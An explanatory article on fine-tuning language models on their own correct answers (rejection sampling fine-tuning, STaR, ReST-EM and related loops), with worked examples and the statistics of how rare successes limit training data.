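# Fine-tuning a language model on its own correct answers, and why this fails when correct answers are rare

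## What it means to train a model on its own correct answers

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers can improve a model on tasks with known answers without paying anyone to write new training text. They have the model attempt each question several times, keep the attempts that end in the right answer, and train the model further on those. This is usually called rejection sampling fine-tuning. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, that the name comes from statistics. A statistician who cannot sample from a complicated distribution samples from a simpler one and discards the draws that fail a test. Here, the model's ordinary output is the simpler distribution and its correct output is the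 complicated one.

The main difficulty is that a question the model never answers correctly contributes no training example. If most questions are like this, the resulting dataset is tiny and comes from the questions the model already answers best.

The base model is the model before this fine-tuning begins. It may have gone through only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from the web and other sources, or it may also have been trained to follow instructions.

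### Sampling and prompts

To produce an output, the software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text until it draws an end marker. Because each draw is random, the same question can lead to different outputs.

A setting called temperature controls how much the model's answers to the same question vary. The model computes a score z for each candidate token, and at temperature T the token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 they become 67% and 33%. Near T = 0 the model almost always picks the most likely token, so repeated samples are nearly identical, and drawing more is unlikely to produce a correct answer if the first was wrong. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the common temperature range for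 rejection sampling, with 10 to 30 or more samples per question.

How often a model answers correctly depends on the prompt, the text it receives, as well as on the model itself. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reproduces a well-known example in which a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction to translate English to French and the word "cheese". A few-shot prompt adds solved cases between the two, such as "sea otter" with its French equivalent. These examples don't change the model's weights, but they can change its accuracy. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, the model scored 64.3% on a set of trivia questions zero-shot, 68.0% with one solved example in the prompt and 71.2% with several. Answering zero-shot is usually harder.

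A model can also be prompted to write intermediate steps before its final answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. How much this helps depends on the task and the model. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on training language models on their own correct answers, tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, GPT-J with few-shot prompts got 20.9% right when it answered directly, about the same as guessing. It got 36.6% right when the examples in the prompt included reasoning. On grade-school word problems, adding reasoning to the examples raised its accuracy from 3.0% to 3.1%.

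### What the fine-tuning step does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of target outputs that somebody has supplied. For a prompt x and a target made up of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the quantity to minimize, called the loss, is

L = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

A target token that the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one at 0.1 adds about 2.3, so low-probability tokens account for most of the loss. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it.

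Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pre-training. But in practice, according to Lambert, SFT leaves the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers and not questions, and it uses a learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pre-training to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

The training formula has no term for correctness. Training on a wrong solution makes it more probable, just as training on a correct one does. Rejection sampling fine-tuning therefore controls quality only by choosing which solutions to train on.

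### Checkers and success rates

The checker makes that choice. For arithmetic, it can be an answer key. In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to find the sum of all primes below 20, and a short script extracts the final number from its output and returns 1 if it matches the correct answer, 77, and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the checker is normally a set of unit tests, which run the program on inputs with known results. For example, a Fibonacci function passes if it returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) preferred tests to comparison with a reference program because two correct programs can look very different. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

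A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal argument, while answer keys and unit tests check only the final result. A muddled derivation can therefore pass an answer-key check if it happens to reach the correct answer.

The success rate, p, is the probability that one sampled answer to a given question passes the checker. It can vary widely between questions that look similar. Chen and colleagues give three example problems for Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model. Its success rate was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of letters in groups of three.

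Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. For a single question it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the probability that one sample is correct. With ten samples, the problem with p = 0.17 yields a correct program about 84% of the time, and the problem with p = 0.005 about 5% of the time. With a hundred samples, the second figure rises to 39%. Over the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

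p has to be estimated from samples, and plugging a measured rate into the formula gives a figure that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct answer. They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one mid-sized model, it was 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, since variety helps only when there are many attempts.

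### One question, four samples

Here is an invented question. A bakery bakes 50 rolls, throws away 8, packs the rest in bags of 6 and sells every bag for 4 dollars. How much does it take in? The answer key holds a single number, 28. Four samples from the model might look like this:

| Sampled solution | Final answer | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ÷ 6 makes 8 full bags, with 2 rolls over. 8 × 4 = 32. | 32 | 0 |
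| 50 − 8 = 42 rolls left. 42 ÷ 6 = 7 bags. 7 × 4 = 28. | 28 | 1 |
| 50 − 8 = 42 rolls left. 42 × 4 = 168. | 168 | 0 |
| 50 − 8 = 42 rolls left. 42 ÷ 6 = 8 bags. 8 × 4 = 32. | 32 | 0 |

The resulting training pair has the question as its prompt and the full text of the successful solution as its target, including the subtraction, the division, the multiplication and the answer, 28. The other three samples are not used for training. SFT then makes each step of the successful solution slightly more probable. The hope is that learning to subtract the discarded rolls before packing carries over to other questions.

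Many developers use the same procedure for tasks without a right answer, such as writing a helpful reply. They replace the checker with a reward model, a second network that scores outputs by how much people would like them. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four outputs each, scored between 0.2 and 0.9. Taking the best output for each prompt gives five training examples, one of which scores only 0.6. Taking the five best outputs overall also gives five examples, but one prompt drops out and another appears twice. Both methods rank the outputs, so they always select some for training. If a checker instead scores each output 1 or 0 and all twenty get 0, the dataset is empty.

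### Why the model has to write the reasoning

A simpler method is to fine-tune on the answer key, which already holds every correct answer. Zelikman and colleagues tried this with GPT-J on the grade-school problems, using the final answers to the entire training set, and accuracy on new problems rose from 3.0% to 5.8%.

Datasets often pair questions with final answers but omit the reasoning, because a final answer is easier to record than a worked solution. Zelikman and colleagues discuss three ways to supply the reasoning. Human annotators can write it out, but this is expensive and they can't do it for every task of interest. Hand-made templates can generate it automatically, but only where someone already knows a general method for solving the problems. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt takes little effort, but the model then generally performs much worse than one fine-tuned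 on a large set of answers.

The model writes solutions and is trained on those whose final answers match the answer key. The assumption is that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is, on the whole, better than reasoning that doesn't. If the model wrote only final answers, the method would be pointless, because the answers left after filtering would be a subset of the answer key.

### Self-training, distillation and reinforcement learning

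Training a model on its own output is much older than language models. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) surveys the classical version, in which the model is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier first learns from a small set of labelled examples, then predicts labels for a large unlabelled set. Predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold join the training data as pseudo-labels. The cycle repeats until no unlabelled example exceeds the threshold.

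*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026) traces self-training back at least to Yarowsky's work in 1995, and its use in deep learning for images to *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013). Lee treated the model's most probable class for each unlabelled image as its true label. On handwritten digits, with only 600 labelled images, this cut the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%.

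The filter in self-training is confidence, and no answer key enters into it. *Improving Cross-Lingual Reading Comprehension with Self-Training* (2021) applies the idea to question answering: the model proposes several answers with a confidence for each, and the top one becomes the label if its confidence is high enough. A rule of this sort, with agreement between samples as the measure of confidence, would have gone wrong on the bakery question, where 32 came up twice and 28 once. It also has the opposite weakness to a checker. Lowering the threshold always produces more data, but wrong labels get in, and Amini and colleagues describe how one round's mistakes snowball through the next. (Model collapse, the decay of models trained over generations on unfiltered machine output, likewise comes from bad data and not from a lack of it.)

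In *UNO-DST*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on its own zero-shot outputs for a task that involves extracting facts, such as the name of a hotel, from a conversation. They had no labels in the new domain, so they kept an output only if the model could recover the original query from it. Average accuracy rose from 36.6% to 40.8% after one round and levelled off at 42.7%, although accuracy in the taxi domain fell slightly in the first round. As an upper bound, they used "oracular selection", which keeps only correct outputs. Rejection sampling fine-tuning normally selects outputs this way, because it starts with an answer key.

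In distillation, the developer fine-tunes a model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher) instead of on the student's own outputs. The teacher can supply solutions to questions that the student would never get right, so the student's success rate doesn't limit the data. The distinction is not always clear in practice, since some developers mix outputs from several models into one rejection sampling dataset.

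Reinforcement learning (RL) with a binary reward is the closest relative. Lambert describes it as a cycle: sample several answers to several questions, adjust the weights towards the correct ones, and go round again. The mathematics shows how near the two methods are. The simplest form of RL changes the weights in the direction

average over samples of r × ∇ log P(sample | question),

where r is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, and ∇ log P is the change in weights that would make that output more probable. Every wrong output multiplies to zero. What remains is SFT on the correct ones, which is why Zelikman and colleagues call their own procedure an approximation to this kind of RL.

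The main practical difference between rejection sampling fine-tuning and RL is that rejection sampling fine-tuning collects a whole batch of outputs from a fixed model and then trains on it, while RL keeps drawing new samples from the model as it changes. Lambert contrasts the one or two passes over the data that are typical of SFT with the hundreds or thousands of passes over the same questions that RL can involve. Many RL algorithms also subtract the average reward for a question's samples from each sample's reward, which makes failed outputs less likely when others succeed. If every sample fails, though, the differences are all zero and the question has no effect on the weights, just as in rejection sampling fine-tuning.

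### Expert iteration

The idea of alternating between finding good solutions and imitating them comes mostly from game-playing programs. Anthony and colleagues introduced it as expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) and tested it on the board game Hex. A slow "expert" searches through possible continuations of the game to find strong moves, and a fast "apprentice", a neural network, learns to imitate them. The improved network then guides the search, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) places AlphaZero, DeepMind's superhuman chess, Go and shogi program, in the same family.

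Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration and compare the filter on final answers to the expert's feedback. With a language model, drawing many samples and checking them replaces the search, and fine-tuning replaces the apprentice's imitation. The analogy breaks down when correct answers are rare, because sampling and checking can leave nothing to train on, while a search over a board position always produces a move for the apprentice to copy, even if a poor one.

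## The generate, filter and fine-tune loop

One pass of sampling, checking and fine-tuning usually gives a somewhat better model, which can answer some questions the first one got wrong. Repeating the procedure can therefore produce a larger training set. Zelikman and colleagues built STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) on this idea.

### STaR, step by step

STaR starts with a pre-trained model M, a set of questions with known final answers, and a handful of solved examples (ten, say) that include reasoning. The full method also gives the model a second attempt at failed questions with the correct answer as a hint. Without that step, it works like this:

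1. Copy M and call the copy M₀.
2. In round n, put the solved examples in front of each question and have Mₙ₋₁ write its reasoning and a final answer. It writes one solution per question, always choosing the most likely next token.
3. Compare each final answer with the answer key. Keep the question, reasoning and answer if they match, and discard the solution if they don't.
4. Fine-tune the original model M on everything kept in this round. The result is Mₙ.
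5. Go back to step 2 with Mₙ, and stop when accuracy levels off.

In step 4, training restarts from M each time, using the solutions written by the improved model but not its weights. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new questions suffers. They trained for 40 steps in the first round and increased the number by 20% each round until the thirtieth, which had 7,912 steps, and then kept it constant.

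Every round uses the same questions. A question that M₀ gets wrong can enter the training set in round two only if something M₁ learned from other questions helps with it. For example, without hints, GPT-J generally did badly at adding numbers of a given length until it did well with numbers one digit shorter. Improvement ends when a round produces no newly solved questions.

### Why failed samples drop out of the gradient

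The RL formula that gives failed samples no weight takes only a few steps to derive. Take one question x, and let r(s) be the reward for output s, either 1 or 0. The model's expected score is

J = Σ P(s | x) r(s),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. Because r is always 0 or 1, J is the success rate p. The change in weights that raises J fastest is its gradient,

∇J = Σ r(s) ∇P(s | x).

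There are far too many possible outputs to compute this sum directly. But the gradient of log P is ∇P divided by P, so ∇P equals P ∇log P, and

∇J = Σ P(s | x) r(s) ∇log P(s | x).

Each term now has the weight P(s | x), which makes the sum an average over the outputs that the model itself produces. Software can estimate an average from k samples:

∇J ≈ (1/k) [r(s₁) ∇log P(s₁ | x) + … + r(sₖ) ∇log P(sₖ | x)].

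Only the second of the four samples on the bakery question scored 1, so the estimate there is ¼ ∇log P(s₂ | x). The third sample correctly found that 42 rolls were left and omitted only the step of putting them in bags, but it contributes nothing to the estimate, just like the first sample, which left out the discarded rolls.

This depends on scoring failures as 0. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) score correct outputs as 1 and failures as −1, so training makes failed outputs less likely. Averaged over infinitely many samples, both scorings give updates in the same direction, because ∇log P averages to zero over a model's own outputs. With only a few samples, the updates can differ a lot. If all four samples fail, scoring them as 0 leaves the weights unchanged, while scoring them as −1 lowers the probability of all four outputs.

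Learning from wrong answers instead of discarding them can do harm. When Xiong and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with four samples per question, including the questions where every sample was wrong significantly hurt performance. They also compared plain policy-gradient training with GRPO, the RL algorithm that DeepSeek used for its R1 model. GRPO subtracts the question's average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so it skips questions whose samples all fail. Skipping them accounted for most of its advantage over the plain method.

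STaR only approximates the formula above. It takes the model's most likely solution instead of a random sample, which makes the estimate less noisy but may bias which kinds of reasoning the model produces. It also reuses the same solutions for many training steps. From the second round on, the solutions come from Mₙ₋₁, while training starts from M.

### The expectation-maximization view

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) gives another derivation that fits these restarts better. Its version of the loop is called ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, an old statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is the reasoning that leads to the known final answer.

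The goal is to raise log p, the logarithm of the success rate. Let q be any probability distribution over the correct outputs to a question. Then

log p ≥ Σ q(s) log P(s | x) − Σ q(s) log q(s).

The right-hand side is a lower bound on log p, and EM raises it in two alternating steps.

- **E-step:** Hold the model fixed and choose the q that makes the bound as high as possible. The best choice is q(s) = P(s | x) / p for correct outputs and 0 for all others. With this q, the two sides are equal.
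- **M-step:** Hold q fixed and change the weights to raise Σ q(s) log P(s | x). This is SFT with targets drawn from q.

Suppose a model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.20, another 0.05, and wrong outputs the remaining 0.75. The success rate p is 0.25, so q, the model's distribution over correct solutions only, assigns 0.8 to the first solution and 0.2 to the second. We can draw from q by sampling from the model and discarding the wrong outputs, which is rejection sampling in the statistical sense. The lower bound on log p equals log p after the E-step and rises in the M-step, so log p must rise at least as much.

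The goal of the M-step is to find the best weights given q. This goal doesn't depend on where the search starts, so restarting from the base model is as valid as continuing from the latest one. When p = 0, the formula for q divides by zero, so there is no distribution to train on.

The guarantee of improvement assumes that both steps are exact, but in practice q comes from a few dozen samples and training stops early. It also covers only the training questions, so a model could raise log p on all of them by memorizing solutions and get no better at new ones.

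### Four versions of the loop

*Beyond Human Data* places STaR, rejection sampling fine-tuning and ReST in the EM framework. It uses rejection sampling fine-tuning as defined in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) introduced ReST. These three methods and the one introduced in *Beyond Human Data* differ mainly in their settings. The datasets in the table are GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and APPS (programming problems).

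| | STaR | Rejection sampling fine-tuning | ReST | ReST-EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples per question | 1 | 100 | 25, 100 or 1,000, depending on the dataset | 32 on MATH, 64 on APPS |
| Rounds of sampling | Until accuracy levels off (36 on GSM8K) | 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 on MATH |
| Training starts from | The original model | The pre-trained model | The latest model | The base model |
| Limit per question | 1 | One solution per distinct list of equations | None, but a minimum score | 10 |
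| Human-written solutions in the training data | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. They sampled 100 solutions per training question from the result, removed those with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, and kept one for each distinct list of equations. Finally, they fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the human and machine solutions together. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion one. (Their best-known figure for the smaller model, 49.3%, comes from pooling the solutions of several models.)

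The 33-billion-parameter model's accuracy barely changed, from 54.6% to 54.5%, even though an average of 88.7 of its 100 samples per question were correct. The correct samples contained only 2.78 distinct lists of equations per question, compared with 5.25 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Yuan and colleagues think the larger model had overfitted the training questions and was mostly repeating the same solutions.

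ReST was designed for machine translation, where a reward model gives each candidate translation a score instead of a pass or fail. In a "Grow" step, the model writes many translations of each sentence. Several "Improve" steps then fine-tune the model on the candidates that score above a threshold, which rises with each step, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. On a German-to-English dataset, the average score rose from 70.9 with ordinary SFT to 77.8 after one Grow step and four Improve steps. A second Grow step with three Improve steps raised it to 83.1.

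A fixed threshold can leave a difficult sentence with no training data. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore also tried keeping the best few percent of candidates for each sentence, with broadly similar results. This doesn't help when a checker returns only 0 or 1, because all wrong answers get the same score and can't be ranked.

Restarting from the base model each round, instead of continuing from the latest fine-tuned model, affects performance on other tasks more than on the training task. Singh and colleagues trained models both ways on APPS and found similar accuracy on that benchmark. But restarting gave substantially better results on HumanEval, which the model had not trained on.

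A question with a 90% success rate produces far more correct solutions than one with a 5% rate, so easy questions dominate the sampled data. The exact E-step avoids this imbalance by dividing by the success rate p, which gives every question the same total weight. A cap of 10 solutions per question moves the data part of the way towards equal weighting.

The methods also differ in how they prompt the model. STaR depends on solved examples in the prompt, because a model like GPT-J, trained only to continue text, needs worked solutions to imitate. Including the examples during fine-tuning as well raised STaR's accuracy from 60.9% to 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, the multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. ReST-EM also used solved examples. Yuan and colleagues could sample without examples because they had already fine-tuned their models on human solutions. An instruction-tuned model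 can also work from just a request to reason step by step, so nobody has to write examples, but the model gets no guidance from them.

### Results on GPT-J and PaLM 2

STaR's original results are now mainly of historical interest. Without hints, STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 36.6% to 68.8%. Fine-tuning the same model directly on the answer key gave 60.0%. STaR did better even though its final training set covered only 69.7% of the training questions, presumably because its data included reasoning.

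On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% after 36 rounds. A success rate of 3.1% on the 7,473 training questions would give roughly 230 solutions in the first round. The final dataset covered 25% of the training questions, or nearly 1,900. So the loop can improve a model that starts with low accuracy, although three-quarters of the questions were missing from the final dataset. The gap between 25% of training questions and 10.1% of test questions suggests that some of the progress was specific to the training questions.

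ReST-EM applied the loop to PaLM 2, a much stronger family of Google models. Sampling 32 solutions for each of the 7,500 MATH training problems produced 240,000 solutions per round. The model solved about 5,000 of the problems at least once, so the cap of 10 solutions per problem left at most about 50,000 training examples. Accuracy on the MATH test set rose by 5.94 percentage points for the smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 for the larger one. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The fine-tuned model also had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested.

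Singh and colleagues tested whether extra rounds help more than extra samples from the base model. Drawing three times as many MATH solutions from the base model and training once gave 40.3% accuracy, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Samples from an improved model were thus more useful than additional samples from the base model, though the differences are small and come from single runs.

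On APPS, by contrast, most of the gain came in the first round. In the second, test accuracy fell on both APPS and HumanEval, even though accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has only 2,342 training problems, about a third as many as MATH. The EM guarantee doesn't rule out this decline because it applies only to the success rate on the training questions.

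Gains also depended on the starting success rate. Singh and colleagues sorted MATH questions by how often the base model answered them correctly. Every group improved, but questions with starting rates of 25% to 75% gained the most, and those below 25% gained less.

### Are the model's solutions better than human ones?

Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the model's own solutions worked substantially better than fine-tuning on the human-written solutions that come with MATH and APPS. The comparison isn't quite fair, since each question had up to ten machine solutions but usually only one human solution.

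They therefore ran a stricter test on MATH, using only the 5,000 or so questions that the model had solved. They fine-tuned one copy of PaLM 2 on the human solution to each question and another on one of the model's own correct solutions, chosen at random. The copy trained on the model's solutions still scored higher. Running the full loop, with several solutions per question and three rounds, raised accuracy further.

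Their explanation is that the model's own solutions are closer to what it would write anyway. This makes sense because a human solution may skip steps or use unusual wording, so much of SFT goes into training the model to imitate tokens to which it assigns low probability. The model's own solutions already have a fairly high probability, so training can mostly make it generate them more often.

But the strict test leaves out the roughly 2,500 questions that the model never solved, for which only human solutions are available. The result shows that a model's own answers are good training material where they exist, but it gives no reason to discard human solutions to questions that are too hard for the model.

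### The loop in 2025 and 2026

Later work has applied the loop to instruction-tuned models that start from much higher success rates. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 models. In each round, the model writes ten solutions per training question, and those whose answers don't match the answer key are removed. The next model trains on a random selection of the remaining solutions, with at most one per question. Training continues from the latest model, unlike in STaR. Each round's solutions replace the previous ones, and the dataset stays at 2,000 examples on GSM8K, so more data can't explain any improvement in later rounds.

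The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model went from 41.9% to 52.5% on GSM8K in the first round, then to 56.0%, 56.9% and 57.6% in the next three. The 9-billion model went from 66.4% to 81.1%, and two more rounds added only 1.3 points. The 70-billion Llama model rose from 78.6% to 91.5% in a single round with 6,000 examples. The 1-billion Llama model rose only from 18.2% to 20.8%.

Filtering accounted for most of the gain. When Costello and colleagues trained the small Gemma model on 2,000 unfiltered solutions, it reached 45.1%, compared with 52.5% for filtered ones. The gain of about three points from unfiltered solutions may partly come from learning the answer format, because their test accepted an answer only if its format matched exactly.

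The same method helped much less on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The small Gemma model rose from 0.90% to 1.14% after four rounds, and the 9-billion-parameter model rose from 5.1% to 7.9%. With only 140 test problems, the small model's gain is too small to mean much.

Comparisons with reinforcement learning have had mixed results. Xiong and colleagues tested RAFT, a version of the loop that samples new answers for each batch of 1,024 questions and trains only on the correct ones. Using about 860,000 mathematics problems, RAFT raised the average accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%. A refined version, which corrects for how the model has changed since it generated the answers, reached 56.1%, almost the same as the 56.3% reached by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. RAFT improved faster at first, but its outputs soon became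 less varied and GRPO overtook it.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger gap between fine-tuning on correct samples and GRPO. The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and then report, for example, how many were left. Chaudhry drew 192 samples for each of 100 questions from Qwen3-4B-Base and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. Accuracy on new questions was 67.3% before training and 65.9% to 69.6% after it, depending on the choice of questions, even with the best of nine training settings. GRPO reached 74.3% to 78.8%. Three rounds of the loop, with fresh samples each time, closed about 30% of the gap in the main comparison.

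These results are compatible because the methods differed. RAFT resampled constantly and had hundreds of thousands of questions, while Chaudhry's main version sampled once and trained repeatedly on at most 100. Chaudhry's version also had no cap on the number of solutions per question. In the mixed-difficulty set, 34 of the 100 questions were hard for the base model, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training solutions. Most of GRPO's advantage was on hard questions, and Chaudhry suggests that a cap might have narrowed it. The experiment covers one artificial task and one model, so it is stronger evidence of a weakness in this recipe than in the loop in general.

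In current practice, the loop is often one stage among several. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world tasks, describes rejection sampling fine-tuning between two stages of RL. The model from the first RL stage writes four solutions per question, and the developers fine-tune a clean pre-trained checkpoint on the solutions that pass the filter. The fine-tuned model then enters the second RL stage. The report credits the approach to DeepSeek-R1.

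Other developers use the loop as preparation for RL or preference training. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) trains models to answer questions about the weather by writing and running code, and keeps at most two correct attempts per question. Before fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter model earned full credit on 31.7% of its attempts, and a 27-billion-parameter model on 55.0%. *ActICL* (2026) sets the same limit and trains each model only on its own successful attempts, to keep the training data within what that model can already do.

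How much the stage adds depends on the model. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compares training that includes the stage with going straight to preference training, which teaches a model to favour better outputs over worse ones. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.8% with the stage and 37.1% without it. For a 27-billion-parameter model already at 79.0%, the difference was only 0.8 points.

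This loop sometimes helps only slightly or makes the model worse. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), training GLM-4.6, a large open model, on its own filtered attempts raised its average score on several benchmarks only from 0.405 to 0.421. Training on unfiltered attempts lowered it to 0.205. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) applied the loop to product recommendation, keeping the first correct answer out of eight samples for each question. After training on these answers, an 8-billion-parameter model's test score fell from 0.237 to 0.211, even though its score had improved on the development set used to choose the checkpoint.

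Many developers now apply the same filter to another model's outputs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls rejection sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training agents, but its own recipe is a form of distillation. In *Marathoner* (2026), the stronger model Kimi K3 attempts the tasks, and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model learns from the attempts that pass every unit test. The pipeline in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains specialist models with fine-tuning and GRPO, then uses distillation in place of its predecessor's final mixed RL stage.

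## The success rate and how much training data it yields

The size of a rejection sampling dataset depends on the success rate p and the number of samples per question, k. If the model, prompt and temperature stay fixed, each sample passes the checker independently with probability p.

Each sample is correct with probability p, so it contributes p correct outputs on average. Drawing k samples for a question yields kp correct outputs on average.

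If each sample is correct with probability p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one correct output, pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When kp is far below 1, this is close to kp, so halving the success rate roughly halves the chance that the question enters the dataset.

Let W be the average number of samples needed to get the first correct one. The wait always includes the first sample, and with probability 1 − p that sample is wrong and the wait starts over. So W = 1 + (1 − p)W, which gives W = 1/p. At p = 0.02 the average wait is 50 samples, but 50 samples include a correct one only 64% of the time. Reaching a 95% chance of a correct sample takes 149 samples, or about 3/p.

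### Same average, different datasets

Now take 1,000 questions with 32 samples each.

| Success rates | Expected correct samples | Expected questions with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All questions at p = 0.02 | 640 | about 476 |
| 20 questions at p = 1, the rest at 0 | 640 | 20 |
| All questions at p = 0.0005 | 16 | about 16 |
| One question at p = 0.5, the rest at 0 | 16 | 1 |

The average success rate is 2% in the first two rows and 0.05% in the last two. The expected number of correct samples depends only on that average, but the number of questions in the dataset also depends on how evenly the successes are spread, because a second correct answer to the same question doesn't add a question. For a given average, uneven rates always give fewer questions than even ones.

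In the first row, about 342 questions have exactly one correct solution, 108 have two and 26 have more. In the second, each of the 20 questions has 32 correct solutions. The model already answers these questions correctly every time, so it has little left to learn from them. A cap of 10 solutions per question, like the one in ReST-EM, barely changes the first dataset and cuts the second to 200 solutions.

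At p = 0.0005, the number of correct samples also depends on luck. The expected number is 16, with a standard deviation of 4, so one run might produce 10 and another 22. Drawing more samples increases the expected number proportionally, and for short answers this can take less compute than it sounds. Collecting 2,000 examples, the number that Costello and colleagues used per round on GSM8K, would take about 4 million samples. In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) generated about 35,000 short mathematical solutions per GPU-hour with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 4 million samples take about 114 GPU-hours. With one success in a million, the same dataset would take about 57,000 GPU-hours.

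Success rates vary across real questions. Tong and colleagues examined MetaMathQA, a dataset that GPT-3.5 generated by rejection sampling on the MATH training questions. The hardest of the five difficulty levels has the most questions, but 51.1% of those questions have no correct solution in the dataset, and the level accounts for only 10.5% of the solutions. This imbalance results from the usual practice of drawing the same number of samples for every question.

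They then used another model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, to sample solutions to each question until 40 were correct. With a limit of 2,048 samples per question, more than 90% of questions reached 40. This took about 5 million samples and produced a dataset of 585,000 solutions. Raising the share of questions above 95%, for this dataset and a second one that favoured hard questions even more, took about 150 million samples.

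The more even dataset was better for some models. Llama 3 8B scored 45.3% on MATH after training on it, compared with 39.7% after training on an equal-sampling dataset of the same size. DeepSeekMath-7B scored about 53% with either dataset, perhaps because it had already learned most of what it could from these questions during pre-training. Tong and colleagues also added one correct solution for each missing question to the equal-sampling dataset, but this barely improved results on MATH. Counting the questions with at least one solution can therefore overstate how useful a dataset is.

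Questions with very low success rates also make extra sampling less effective across a whole set than on a single question. For a single question, doubling the number of samples squares the chance that all of them fail, for example from 10% to 1%. But if success rates across the set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share of questions still unsolved after k samples is 1/(k + 1), so doubling k only about halves it.

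Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this slower decline when Pythia models attempted 128 MATH problems. They prove that if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹, then −log(average pass@k) shrinks in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for large k. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power law for the unsolved share. If b = 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many samples.

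### What 64 failures show

Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cog-DRIFT*, define a hard problem as one that a model fails 64 times out of 64. They take this to mean that the success rate is extremely low, though not zero. To see how low, find the p at which 64 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁶⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64) ≈ 0.046.

If the success rate p were above 4.6%, 64 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. So after 64 straight failures, p is below about 4.6% with 95% confidence. After k straight failures, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/k.

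If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, 64 samples will all be wrong 53% of the time, yet 1,000 samples would yield ten correct answers on average. Showing with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 samples with no correct answer.

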